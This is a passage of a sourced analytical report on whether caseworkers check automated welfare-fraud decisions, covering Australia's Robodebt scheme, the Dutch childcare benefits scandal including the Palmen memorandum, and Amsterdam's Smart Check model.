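Limited capacity may also have mattered. Neither Allegheny nor the county in the *Better Together?* trial investigated more families after staff gained access to scores, so investigating one family probably meant not investigating another. That gives workers a reason to reject weak cases. A fraud office with too few investigators faces the same constraint, but if an official can stop a payment with one click, the office can act on a suspicion with almost no work.

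No study has varied these conditions one at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit workers' access to the original records and their experience of working without a score, but they identified these from their analysis and from conversations with county staff. The strongest warning for fraud control is that even in Allegheny, where conditions were better, workers corrected scores that were too low much more readily than scores that were too high.

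Fraud agencies could repeat the Allegheny test without deceiving anyone. Payroll and tax records contain errors that employers later correct, so an agency could recalculate old flags with the corrected data. It could then take claims that had looked the same on the reviewer's screen and compare how often reviewers refused those that keep their flag and those that lose it. If the refusal rates were equal, human review would not have protected honest claimants from those errors.

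## Australia's Robodebt: sworn evidence on targets and dissent

Australian benefit staff told a public inquiry that they had lost much of the freedom Allegheny's call workers had to open a family's records and act on what they found. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the benefits service Centrelink, used tax records to demand money back from current and former claimants under an unlawful scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

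The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could compel people to give evidence. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the announcement in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its evidence came from staff who objected, the managers above them, and emails written at the time. It made 57 recommendations.

### How averaging created a debt

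Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. Employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), DHS divided a person's annual earnings equally among the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

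Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. He truthfully declares no earnings while on benefit. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
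|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$150 |

He owes nothing. Averaging moves half of his wages into the months when he had none, which creates an apparent overpayment of A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 in total. DHS could add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$5,005.

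He would have had no debt if his employer had reported the exact dates of the job and DHS had averaged his wages over only those dates. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next.

DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had worked out by hand, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small or in the claimant's favour, so the figure does not mean that 95% of those people owed nothing.

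DHS had matched benefit claims against tax data for years, but had treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacting the claimant and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, DHS planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, about 14 times as many per tax year, mostly without staff. DHS now treated a discrepancy as proof unless the claimant could disprove it.

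Claimants might need payslips from five years earlier, but the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. According to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times, DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to get people to respond online.

Robodebt applied a fixed rule, not a fraud score, and anyone with the right payslips could show where the rule had gone wrong. In one way this makes the staff evidence more worrying, because the scheme went on for years even though staff could explain the mistake exactly, which they can rarely do with a bare score.

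In another respect, the evidence applies less well to caseworkers' deference, because much of the scheme ran without caseworkers and staff could not defer to debts they never saw. The relevant staff are those who handled files in the manual version that began in July 2015, answered people's queries, or reviewed disputed debts.

### What caseworkers told the Royal Commission

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, thought the new procedure did not collect the information she needed to investigate a discrepancy. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with her assistant director and director. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her warning that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". Taylor complained that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed.

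On 25 January 2017, while newspapers were attacking the scheme, the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled. The Canberra Times dates this reply to February, while the government's summary gives 25 January, the date of Campbell's message. Taylor described herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns inside the department. The exhibit list for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022) includes an email from her titled "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary".

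She then met senior officials, who assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The Royal Commission later found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

Taylor spoke up and plainly did not trust the computer too much, but she lacked the authority to change the procedure. Her emails are excellent evidence that a caseworker recognised the problem early, but to measure deference we would need to know how many doubtful debts she and her colleagues raised anyway.

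Another long-serving Centrelink worker took similar concerns to a journalist in January 2017. In extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the worker said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that claimants or employers had already supplied. The worker also described income being counted twice, and instructions that made it harder for officers to correct mistakes. If this account and Taylor's are right, DHS had removed the check that helped Allegheny's staff compensate for faulty scores.

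Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for DHS, dictated a response less than 15 minutes after hearing of the journalist's enquiry, without addressing the incorrect debts. A statement to the media dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect, although DHS had recognised that it needed a manual check. The Royal Commission regarded the new check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. But a manual check would not have been enough on its own, because an officer who must apply the average will reproduce its mistakes.

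Luke Baker, an authorised review officer between 2014 and 2017, told the Royal Commission that there was "no rationale" for how debts appeared in the system, according to InDaily (2023). The debt team had previously explained each debt, but under Robodebt it did not, and staff received no training in how to review decisions based on averaging. A reviewer could redo the calculation if the claimant had kept enough payslips. Otherwise, he would have had little basis for disputing the debt except his own doubts.

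A former compliance officer who testified under the pseudonym Craig Simpson worked on the scheme from May to December 2015. He described a "total obsession" with key performance indicators and a spreadsheet that ranked staff. He said people who tried to raise concerns were effectively told to "shut up".

A ranking can discourage careful work even if nobody threatens the people at the bottom. Suppose an officer can finish a file in 20 minutes by accepting the averaged income, but needs two hours if she contacts the employer and recalculates the debt. A colleague who accepts the average will finish six files for each one of hers. If managers rank staff by completed files, she will rank below him, and finding that no debt is owed will not improve her position.

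### From the budget to the caseworker's desk

The indicators Simpson described were subordinate to much larger targets. Karen Harfield, the DHS general manager for customer compliance, learned in about September 2016 that averaging affected more people than the department had intended. According to The New Daily (2022), she told the Royal Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions.

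The government had announced in its 2015 budget that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The proposal that went to Cabinet projected A$1.1 billion in gross savings from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. The budget therefore included money from these cases before anyone had checked them. If checking had shown that half of the discrepancies were innocent, the other half would have had to bring in about A$2,540 each to reach the same total.

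By 2014, staff in the compliance branch were under increasing pressure to carry out more reviews, and the branch proposed using averaging more widely. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, soon promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", so officials knew what kind of proposal he would welcome.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Several DSS managers also opposed the proposal in writing. But the version that reached Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and included a claim that the method of calculating overpayments would not change. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew this was misleading but stayed silent, knowing that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the promised savings depended on averaging.

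In a pilot later that year, about 60% of the 2,600 people involved did not respond when DHS tried to contact them. If the full scheme went the same way, most of its debts would rest on averages that nobody had confirmed. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell, but a general manager stopped it from reaching her. The Royal Commission thought that Campbell might have preferred to hear the results orally, or that officials might have been afraid to bring her bad news, a fear one manager described in his evidence.

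According to the extracts from Self Employed Australia, senior officials in 2016 measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. They reported these figures to the minister but left out staff concerns. He therefore heard about results that caseworkers could improve by working faster, but little about accuracy, which often improved only when they slowed down.

DHS also said publicly that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. But the 80% figure did not show that the system was right in those cases, because it counted debts created by averaging in the same way as real overpayments.

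Harfield's evidence suggests that savings targets put managers in much the same position as the caseworker in the earlier model of blame, because they would miss their targets if they restored proper checks.

### What happened to people who objected

The evidence described here includes no confirmed case of a caseworker losing a job, a promotion or a contract for objecting. Much of the public discussion of Robodebt fails to distinguish between objectors being ignored and being punished.

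| Reported consequence | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Managers did not act on warnings | Taylor's emails and the Royal Commission's finding about Campbell | Strong |
| Managers told staff to be quiet | Simpson's testimony | One witness, with similar complaints from anonymous staff |
| Staff received threats | A union leader's statement in The Canberra Times | Second-hand, with no names or details |
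| Staff left because they felt silenced | Anonymous accounts mentioned by Macdonald | Plausible, but hard to check |
| Staff lost a job, promotion or contract | No confirmed case | Not established |

Taylor retired because she believed that nothing would change. Her account does not suggest that anybody forced her out, so her departure belongs with the resignations rather than the sanctions. As with a sanction, though, the department lost an experienced officer who understood the error.

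The lack of confirmed dismissals is also less reassuring for temporary workers. DHS increasingly used short-term contract staff, and from 2018 it brought in people from labour hire companies. An agency can remove such workers by letting their contracts end. If DHS did this to someone who had complained, there might be no dismissal to investigate and no written reason. This possibility weakens the evidence but doesn't prove that anyone was removed for complaining.

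The best-documented case of someone yielding to pressure is that of one of the DSS lawyers behind the 2014 advice. In early 2017, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating Robodebt, she wrote new advice that defended averaging as a last resort. According to the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Royal Commission concluded that the new advice was wrong, that she most likely knew this, and that pressure from a colleague had influenced what she wrote.

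Officials who stay silent can also find it harder to speak up later. The Royal Commission inferred that Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at DHS, did not recommend independent legal advice in 2017 because she knew that senior officials did not want it. In 2018 Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as head of the department, asked Musolino whether the scheme was lawful. A frank answer would have raised the question of why Musolino had not said so earlier, and might have exposed her to criticism or discipline. She told Leon that the legal position was strong. The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Musolino had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

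A caseworker could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If she accepts 300 doubtful flags and then objects to the next one, her manager may ask why she accepted the others. Objecting is safest at the start, when she has the least experience of the system and the least evidence that it is wrong.

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had doubted that averaging was legal since early 2017. Her request for outside legal advice was unsuccessful at first, but by May 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, had come to share her concerns. Essex ordered the advice that July, and a law firm sent a draft in August. Lumley got further than Taylor partly because Essex had the authority to act and agreed with her. Even so, averaging continued for more than a year afterward.

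Taylor received public recognition much later, with a Medal of the Order of Australia for service to public administration. Shorten, then the minister for government services, congratulated her in *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour* and called her "a true hero". The recognition may encourage future objectors a little, but no one deciding whether to speak up in 2017 could have counted on it.

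### What happened to those who ran the scheme

Two later investigations examined the conduct of more senior people. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal public service, set up a taskforce to support inquiries into possible breaches of the service's code of conduct. The Royal Commission had referred only current employees, because they could still face sanctions, but the cases considered also included former heads of department.

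The New Daily (2024) reports that the public service commissioner received 16 referrals. He found 12 breaches by Campbell and 13 by Leon. Campbell's included failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. He also found that she had caused averaging to resume in August 2017, when she knew or ought to have known that the resulting debts might be inaccurate. Taylor had warned her about the scheme several months earlier.

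The findings appeared in September 2024. SBS reports that the taskforce named Campbell and Leon but not the ten other public servants found in breach. Both women had left their posts by then. Melissa Donnelly, leader of the main public service union, told AAP that there were "no meaningful consequences for those at the top". Being publicly named and criticised is a real consequence for a senior official, but a mild one given the scheme's size.

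Some public servants defended their behaviour as ethical because they had followed the rules. The inquiry said they should also have considered whether the scheme was sound and fair. That standard is reasonable for a head of department, who can order legal advice, but much harder to apply to a compliance officer who has already complained to her supervisor and director and has been instructed to use the average.

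The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

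The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution. It explains that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, since criminal courts could not use some of the key admissions from its investigation. Its findings of corruption required proof only on the balance of probabilities. It also found that Campbell, Morrison, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another senior DSS official, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

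These results are compatible with the findings that Campbell breached the code of conduct, because an official can fail to act with proper care without being corrupt. But the investigators sometimes judged the same events differently. The Royal Commission thought it reasonable for Leon, as a new head of department, to rely on her chief lawyer's opinion of a tribunal ruling in early 2018, yet the later inquiry found more breaches by Leon than by Campbell. This disagreement is a reason not to treat any single inquiry as the final word on who was to blame.

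For a caseworker, the timing of the findings may matter more than their content. The findings against Campbell came more than seven years after she received Taylor's warning in early 2017, and a penalty that late gives a manager little reason to listen to a caseworker who objects today.

### How far to trust the testimony

The 115 witnesses were not a random sample of Centrelink staff. Many were not caseworkers, and a person who had applied averages without misgivings had little reason to say so. We therefore cannot use the hearings to estimate what proportion of officers objected, deferred or thought the scheme was working well.

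Some of the evidence also came long after the events. When Baker testified in March 2023 about a job he had held between 2014 and 2017, the government had already abandoned Robodebt and repaid its victims, which made it easier for former staff to believe that they had always doubted it. Anonymous submissions need particular caution. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes some in which staff claimed that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. People can easily confuse a suspicion they had at the time with knowledge they gained later.

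Taylor's evidence does not have this weakness, because she set out her concerns in emails in 2016 and 2017. Harfield's account is also valuable because she was a senior manager describing resistance among senior staff, and she had no obvious reason to make her own side look worse. Simpson's evidence is harder to assess. His description of performance pressure fits what the Royal Commission found at higher levels, but it covers only his own experience over eight months.

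Excessive trust in computers is unlikely to explain what these witnesses did, because they testified that they knew the system was wrong, or at least could not see how it was right. Their accounts point to instructions that restricted their checks, missing information and pressure to complete reviews. The testimony does not rule out automation bias among colleagues who never complained, since an officer who trusted income averaging would have seen nothing to report.

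An investigator could use DHS's own files to answer part of that question. They could take a random sample of cases from 2015 and 2016 in which a payslip already on file contradicted the average, then count how often the officer used the payslip. If officers usually used it, the problem lay mainly in cases where they had no evidence. Otherwise, the investigator could ask officers in an anonymous survey whether they had missed the payslip, been instructed to disregard it, or feared what would happen if they used it. The count would give Australia something closer to Poland's override counts, with the advantage that the right answer would often be known.

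### Giving staff a way to be heard

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations directly about frontline staff. It called for genuine consultation with them when new programmes are designed and introduced, and for better ways for them to give feedback. It said managers should have processes to review and respond to that feedback. It also recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline roles.

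Services Australia, as DHS is now called, has promised to carry out the recommendations that apply to it. It reports that in November 2023 the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations, though the Royal Commission's own list has 57. The Anti-Corruption Commission said in 2026 that the government had since implemented the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. It did not say the same about staff feedback, so the government's acceptance of the recommendations does not yet show that a caseworker's warning would have more effect.

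Taylor needed someone who had to investigate her claim and could suspend the procedure if she was right. A new mailbox for complaints would have done little for her, because she had already used a help desk, written to her managers and the head of the department, and met senior officials. Services Australia could show whether staff now have such a person by publishing how many warnings staff give about a system, how long managers take to answer, and how often the system changes as a result.

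## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what officials knew and could say

Sandra Palmen's job as a lawyer in the Dutch tax administration was to advise managers directly and independently, whereas Colleen Taylor had to press her objections to Robodebt on managers who had not asked for them. In a March 2017 memorandum, Palmen told managers that they had unlawfully stopped childcare benefit for about 300 families and should compensate them. Parliament did not see the full text until December 2020.

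Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration's benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back money they had already spent on childcare. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A fraud score helped to choose which families officials checked, and people often cite the case as a warning about algorithms. But officials also picked out families without the score, and the rules they then applied could ruin people over one small mistake.

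### How a small fault became a large debt

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Its share ranges from 33.3% for families with high incomes to 96% for some with low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits office pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement later.

If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid their own share late or only in part, the office could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. Dutch officials called this the "all-or-nothing" approach. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90%. The family receives €10,800 and should pay the remaining €1,200, but pays only €1,000. If the office recalculated the benefit on the €11,800 the childminder received, it would reclaim €180. Under the all-or-nothing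 approach, it reclaimed the full €10,800. A richer family entitled to a third of its costs would have had to repay about €4,000 for the same €200 shortfall.

The office could also give parents a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Amnesty International reports that officials applied it by default to parents they had labelled as fraudsters who received more than €10,000 a year in benefit or owed more than €3,000. The family in the example would exceed both thresholds. The office therefore treated a large debt as a sign of guilt, although the debt was large mainly because the family was poor and used a lot of childcare.

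J.J.M. Uijlenbroek, who headed the tax administration from 2017 to 2020, acknowledged in a written statement to a parliamentary inquiry that repayments sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros and had pushed families into poverty (*Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, 2020).

### The demand for savings

Paying in advance helps parents, but it also lets fraudsters disappear before anyone checks their claims. A criminal gang exploited this by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming benefits in their names. More than 800 Bulgarians received about €4 million in this way between 2007 and 2013. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), political choices had already shifted the office's attention towards fraud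 from 2011, and the Bulgarian case reinforced this.

In 2013 the tax administration introduced a model to score applications and a team, known as CAF, to investigate organised abuse. Amnesty International reports that the new methods had to pay for themselves with money recovered from alleged fraudsters. A hypothetical team costing €1 million a year would need 93 full recoveries of €10,800 to cover its cost, or more than 5,500 recoveries of €180. As with Robodebt, the financial plan gave managers a reason to resist more careful decisions.

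### What the model did and what reviewers saw

The risk classification model gave each new or changed application a score. According to Amnesty International, it added up points for several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points. Its developers had compared past correct and incorrect applications, and part of the model continued to learn from new cases. The office said the model was meant to find incorrect applications rather than fraud, but the office's policy documents treated error and abuse as targets of the same supervision.

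The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application, so a family lost money before anyone had read its file. The official could ask for more evidence and could label the applicant a fraudster, but received no information about why the score was high.

One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty International in 2021 that this did not make nationality a risk factor, because the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Amnesty International rejected the argument because the model still scored foreigners differently from Dutch citizens. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already found this use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de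 staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) confirms that the state secretary endorsed its conclusions in July 2020. According to the technology news site Computable, the authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the office's handling of nationality data.

A reviewer who was given no reason for a check could only search the file for faults, and a long search can make even a correct claim look wrong. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a single trivial fault could cost a family a year's benefit. An official who found a signature missing had confirmed the fault herself by reading the file, so she was not deferring to the score. She would have had to disregard the rule to spare the family.

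The score still affected who suffered. Two families might both have forgotten to sign, but if one had a low score, the system would approve its application without an official checking it. Because non-Dutch applicants received higher scores, officials were more likely to apply the harsh rule to them. Any faults that officials found could then enter the model's training data and further raise the scores of similar families.

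### Suspicion without a score

Many families came under suspicion because of an agency they used or a nationality they shared with other suspects. The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), the accountancy firm PwC's study for the finance ministry, traces the investigation to municipal health-service reports that supposedly pointed to fraud. Investigators visited sixteen childminders in November 2013 and found no evidence of fraud. In April 2014 the benefits office nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters.

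In 2019 a team leader reviewed the CAF 11 file against the tax administration's own audit handbook and found the records too fragmented and incomplete to justify what the office had done to the parents. The officials had acted on a suspicion about the childcare agency, not on a misleading fraud score.

Officials justified such group investigations by assuming, with no figures to support it, that 80% of the people involved were fraudulent and 20% were innocent. Even if this "80/20" assumption had been right, punishing 300 families would have meant knowingly punishing about 60 innocent ones. If only 20% of the agency's clients had been fraudulent, like the flagged claims in the invented example, 240 of the 300 families would have been innocent.

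Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, according to Amnesty International. At least 97% of them came under investigation only because they shared the suspects' nationality. Nextens, a tax news site, reports that a nursery in Almere complained after the office stopped benefits for half of its parents, nearly all of foreign origin.

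### How much deference to the score can explain

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag), criticises legislators for passing a rigid law without a hardship clause, and the benefits office for handling parents in bulk under "overheated" political pressure to fight fraud. It also criticises the administrative courts, which for years upheld a strict reading that the law did not require. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, abandoned that reading only in October 2019.

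Until then, the courts supported officials who reclaimed the full amount, and an official who reclaimed less had to defend departing from settled practice. Under the earlier model of blame, she therefore risked little blame by pursuing a family, even if she thought the result unfair. She may also have believed, wrongly but reasonably, that she had no choice.

The timing also limits how much of the harm can be attributed to the model. The office had been stopping payments on suspicion and asking parents for information afterwards since 2006, seven years before the model existed, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a report by members of the lower house of parliament. Amnesty International, which focuses on the model, does not attribute all of the harm to it either.

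The model probably made matters worse for the families it selected, but counting them would not show how often reviewers deferred to the model. For that, we would need to know what share of the selected applications reviewers cleared and what share they should have cleared. The parliamentary inquiry could not provide these figures because its remit excluded risk profiles and the conduct of junior officials. It mainly examined what ministers and senior officials had known.

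### What Palmen advised

Palmen joined the benefits office in September 2016 to coordinate its legal standards. PwC reports that a manager soon asked her to look at CAF 11, because the National Ombudsman was investigating it. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State rejected the office's appeal in a case that one of the parents had won. Palmen put her advice in writing two days later.

She said that objections from parents had gone unanswered for more than two years and that the office had stopped payments on the wrong legal grounds, according to Nextens. She recommended that the office accept the complaints and pay the parents damages.

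One manager called the memorandum important and said the director should see it, but asked for a change to one sentence. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. The new sentence was that the office could or should have chosen differently. This was arguably a fuller admission by the office, but it left out the fact that managers had bypassed their own legal adviser.

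The management team discussed the memorandum at an away day on 14 March. PwC's account shows that managers set up two working groups, although Nextens, in a less detailed account, reports that nobody acted on the advice. One group took until June 2018 to produce new diagrams of how decisions should be made. The other looked for a settlement with the parents. Palmen had suggested a binding agreement, but the group fairly objected that parents would lose their right to appeal. The office also insisted that parents produce evidence before it paid them. The parents' lawyer replied that demands for evidence had caused many of the problems, and suspended the talks that June.

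Her proposal to end the CAF 11 action also failed. According to an internal email from March 2020, quoted in a draft of PwC's reconstruction, *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021), the office had rejected it.

Palmen voiced her criticism and then resigned, about half a year into the post, according to Nextens. The timing suggests a connection but does not show that anyone forced her out. Her case is strong evidence that a clear warning from a qualified adviser could fail, but weaker evidence of punishment. It also offers little evidence about fraud scores, since CAF 11 did not begin with one.

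### How the memorandum stayed hidden

Nobody sent the memorandum to the management team's secretary, so it never entered the filing system. It also had no date, addressee, author's name or signature. Several later searches and inquiries missed it, mostly for reasons PwC sets out.

| Date | Who wanted information | Why they did not get the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | The tax administration's auditors | They searched the names of files and folders, not their contents |
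| July to November 2019 | The broadcaster RTL Nieuws | The ministry released a covering note but not the draft factsheets, one of which mentioned the memorandum |
| March 2020 | The government's audit service | It heard of the memorandum two days before publishing its report and decided that it fell outside its criteria |
| March 2020 | An official advisory committee on benefits | The committee's contact in the civil service learned of it three days before the final report and did not pass it on |
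| August 2020 | The parliamentary inquiry | The official collecting documents held it back because it had not reached the deputy director-general or anyone above |

The explanation about the advisory committee comes from ministers' answers to questions in the Tweede Kamer. The reason for withholding the memorandum from the inquiry is the most troubling, because it kept a warning from investigators on the grounds that managers had not passed it on. Investigators asking what leaders knew would then find that the leaders had not been told, without learning that someone had tried to tell them.

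The ministry had nearly disclosed Palmen's memorandum earlier. In June 2019 Menno Snel, the state secretary for finance, asked whether anyone had raised doubts about CAF 11. Palmen supplied the memorandum the same day, and officials mentioned it in a draft factsheet. Three days later they replaced that factsheet with one on another subject. An employee also asked a colleague not to circulate the memorandum or save it in the ministry's document system, and later said this was to avoid influencing the reconstruction of how it had been passed on.

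These events led to accusations of a cover-up. According to NL Times, the ministry confirmed that it had received a "signal" that someone might have deliberately made the memorandum disappear, and two news organisations reported that two top officials had lied under oath about knowing of it. PwC found no evidence that the finance minister, the two most senior civil servants involved or Snel had received the memorandum itself. But colleagues had sent the draft factsheets to many people, including both civil servants. One manager from 2017 refused an interview, so PwC's evidence is incomplete. Members of parliament eventually noticed the draft factsheet's reference to the memorandum and asked for the document in October 2020.

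### Other warnings from officials

Other officials had seen a problem before Palmen did. In August 2013 civil servants at the social affairs ministry, which set childcare policy, warned that full repayment was a severe punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong. The parliamentary inquiry lists this warning among the early signals, but the office kept using the all-or-nothing approach for another six years.

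A former employee who had handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 wrote to parliament in November 2019. He said the office had treated parents unfairly and without a sound legal basis, and that he had told his supervisor this several times without result. He wrote after the scandal had broken, so hindsight may have sharpened his account. But it resembles Taylor's experience, and he was well placed to see the damage because he read what parents said in their defence.

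Incorrect statements by the tax administration's leadership also made it harder for outsiders to confirm such warnings. In July 2017 the tax administration told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Until the head of the benefits office corrected this in April 2019, an official who complained about nationality checks would have been contradicting her employer's formal statement to a regulator.

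### Counting the families

Figures for the scandal range from a few hundred families to tens of thousands because they count different groups.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 232 families | Those in the National Ombudsman's 2017 report on CAF 11 |
| 317 clients | Those of the Eindhoven agency whom the office classified as fraudsters in 2014 |
| About 2,200 families | An estimate of those harmed by group investigations similar to CAF 11 |
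| About 8,000 parents | An estimate of others who faced full repayment over small mistakes |
| About 26,000 parents | An estimate of all those wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019 |
| 42,000 parents and caregivers | Those who had come forward as victims by mid-2021 |
| About 70,000 children | Those covered by compensation in June 2021 |

The smaller figures overlap with the larger ones, so adding them would count some families twice. The 42,000 includes people whose cases the authorities had not yet assessed, and leaves out victims who had not come forward. None of these figures is a count of the families the model selected, so no ratio between them measures how much harm the score caused.

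### Compensation and protection

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the office had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. The cabinet's response to the inquiry, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (Rijksoverheid, 2021), included a decision to pay a flat sum at short notice. Amnesty International reports that about 19,000 of the 42,000 people who had come forward had received compensation by mid-2021, and that some of the others would have to wait years. It also criticises the scheme for offering no specific redress for discrimination.

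A flat sum spares parents from proving each loss, but parents who lost more than that still need to know what the office did to them. More recently, lawyers told RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw that the authorities still do not hand over the underlying documents, even when parents ask for them.

The clearest protection on record for officials covered only PwC's investigation. The finance ministry told staff that it would not use the findings in disciplinary proceedings unless they pointed to intent or a suspected crime. This made it safer to talk about the memorandum, but it protected the managers who had set the advice aside as much as the adviser who had given it. It also came four years after she needed support. The parliamentary inquiry said that people who had spoken out against the prevailing view deserved great respect.

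An adviser in Palmen's position would gain more from being able to file signed, dated advice in a register that managers cannot edit. Managers could still reject the advice, but they would know that a court, an ombudsman or parliament could find it.

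## Fraud scoring in use: what audits and agencies disclose

Palmen's memorandum took more than three years to reach the Dutch parliament. Amsterdam, by contrast, handed over the code and documents for its welfare-fraud model as soon as journalists asked for the model in January 2023. This surprised the journalists, who had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports of how it tested the model.

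Outsiders can tell whether caseworkers really check a system's flags only if the agency discloses what caseworkers see, what share of flags prove right, how that share compares with claims picked at random, and how often caseworkers override the system. Amsterdam and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have released more of this information than most agencies, but override figures remain the hardest to find.

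### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select applications for investigation in place of caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject more of those it did investigate, and save €2.4 million a year.

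Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality, sex and age, and chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score.

The city also planned how staff would review the model's flags. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. A colleague then investigated, and an official from another department made the final decision. The city wrote instructions to guard against automation bias and trained staff to use the model's output. Staff could disagree with the model either by dismissing a flag or by sending an unflagged application for investigation.

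An advisory council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age, but in March 2022 it still asked the city to abandon the experiment. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Henk Kroon, who helps claimants in disputes with the city, feared that officers would "hide themselves behind digital walls", which is close to what the theory of blame avoidance predicts.

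### Why the tests looked better than the pilot

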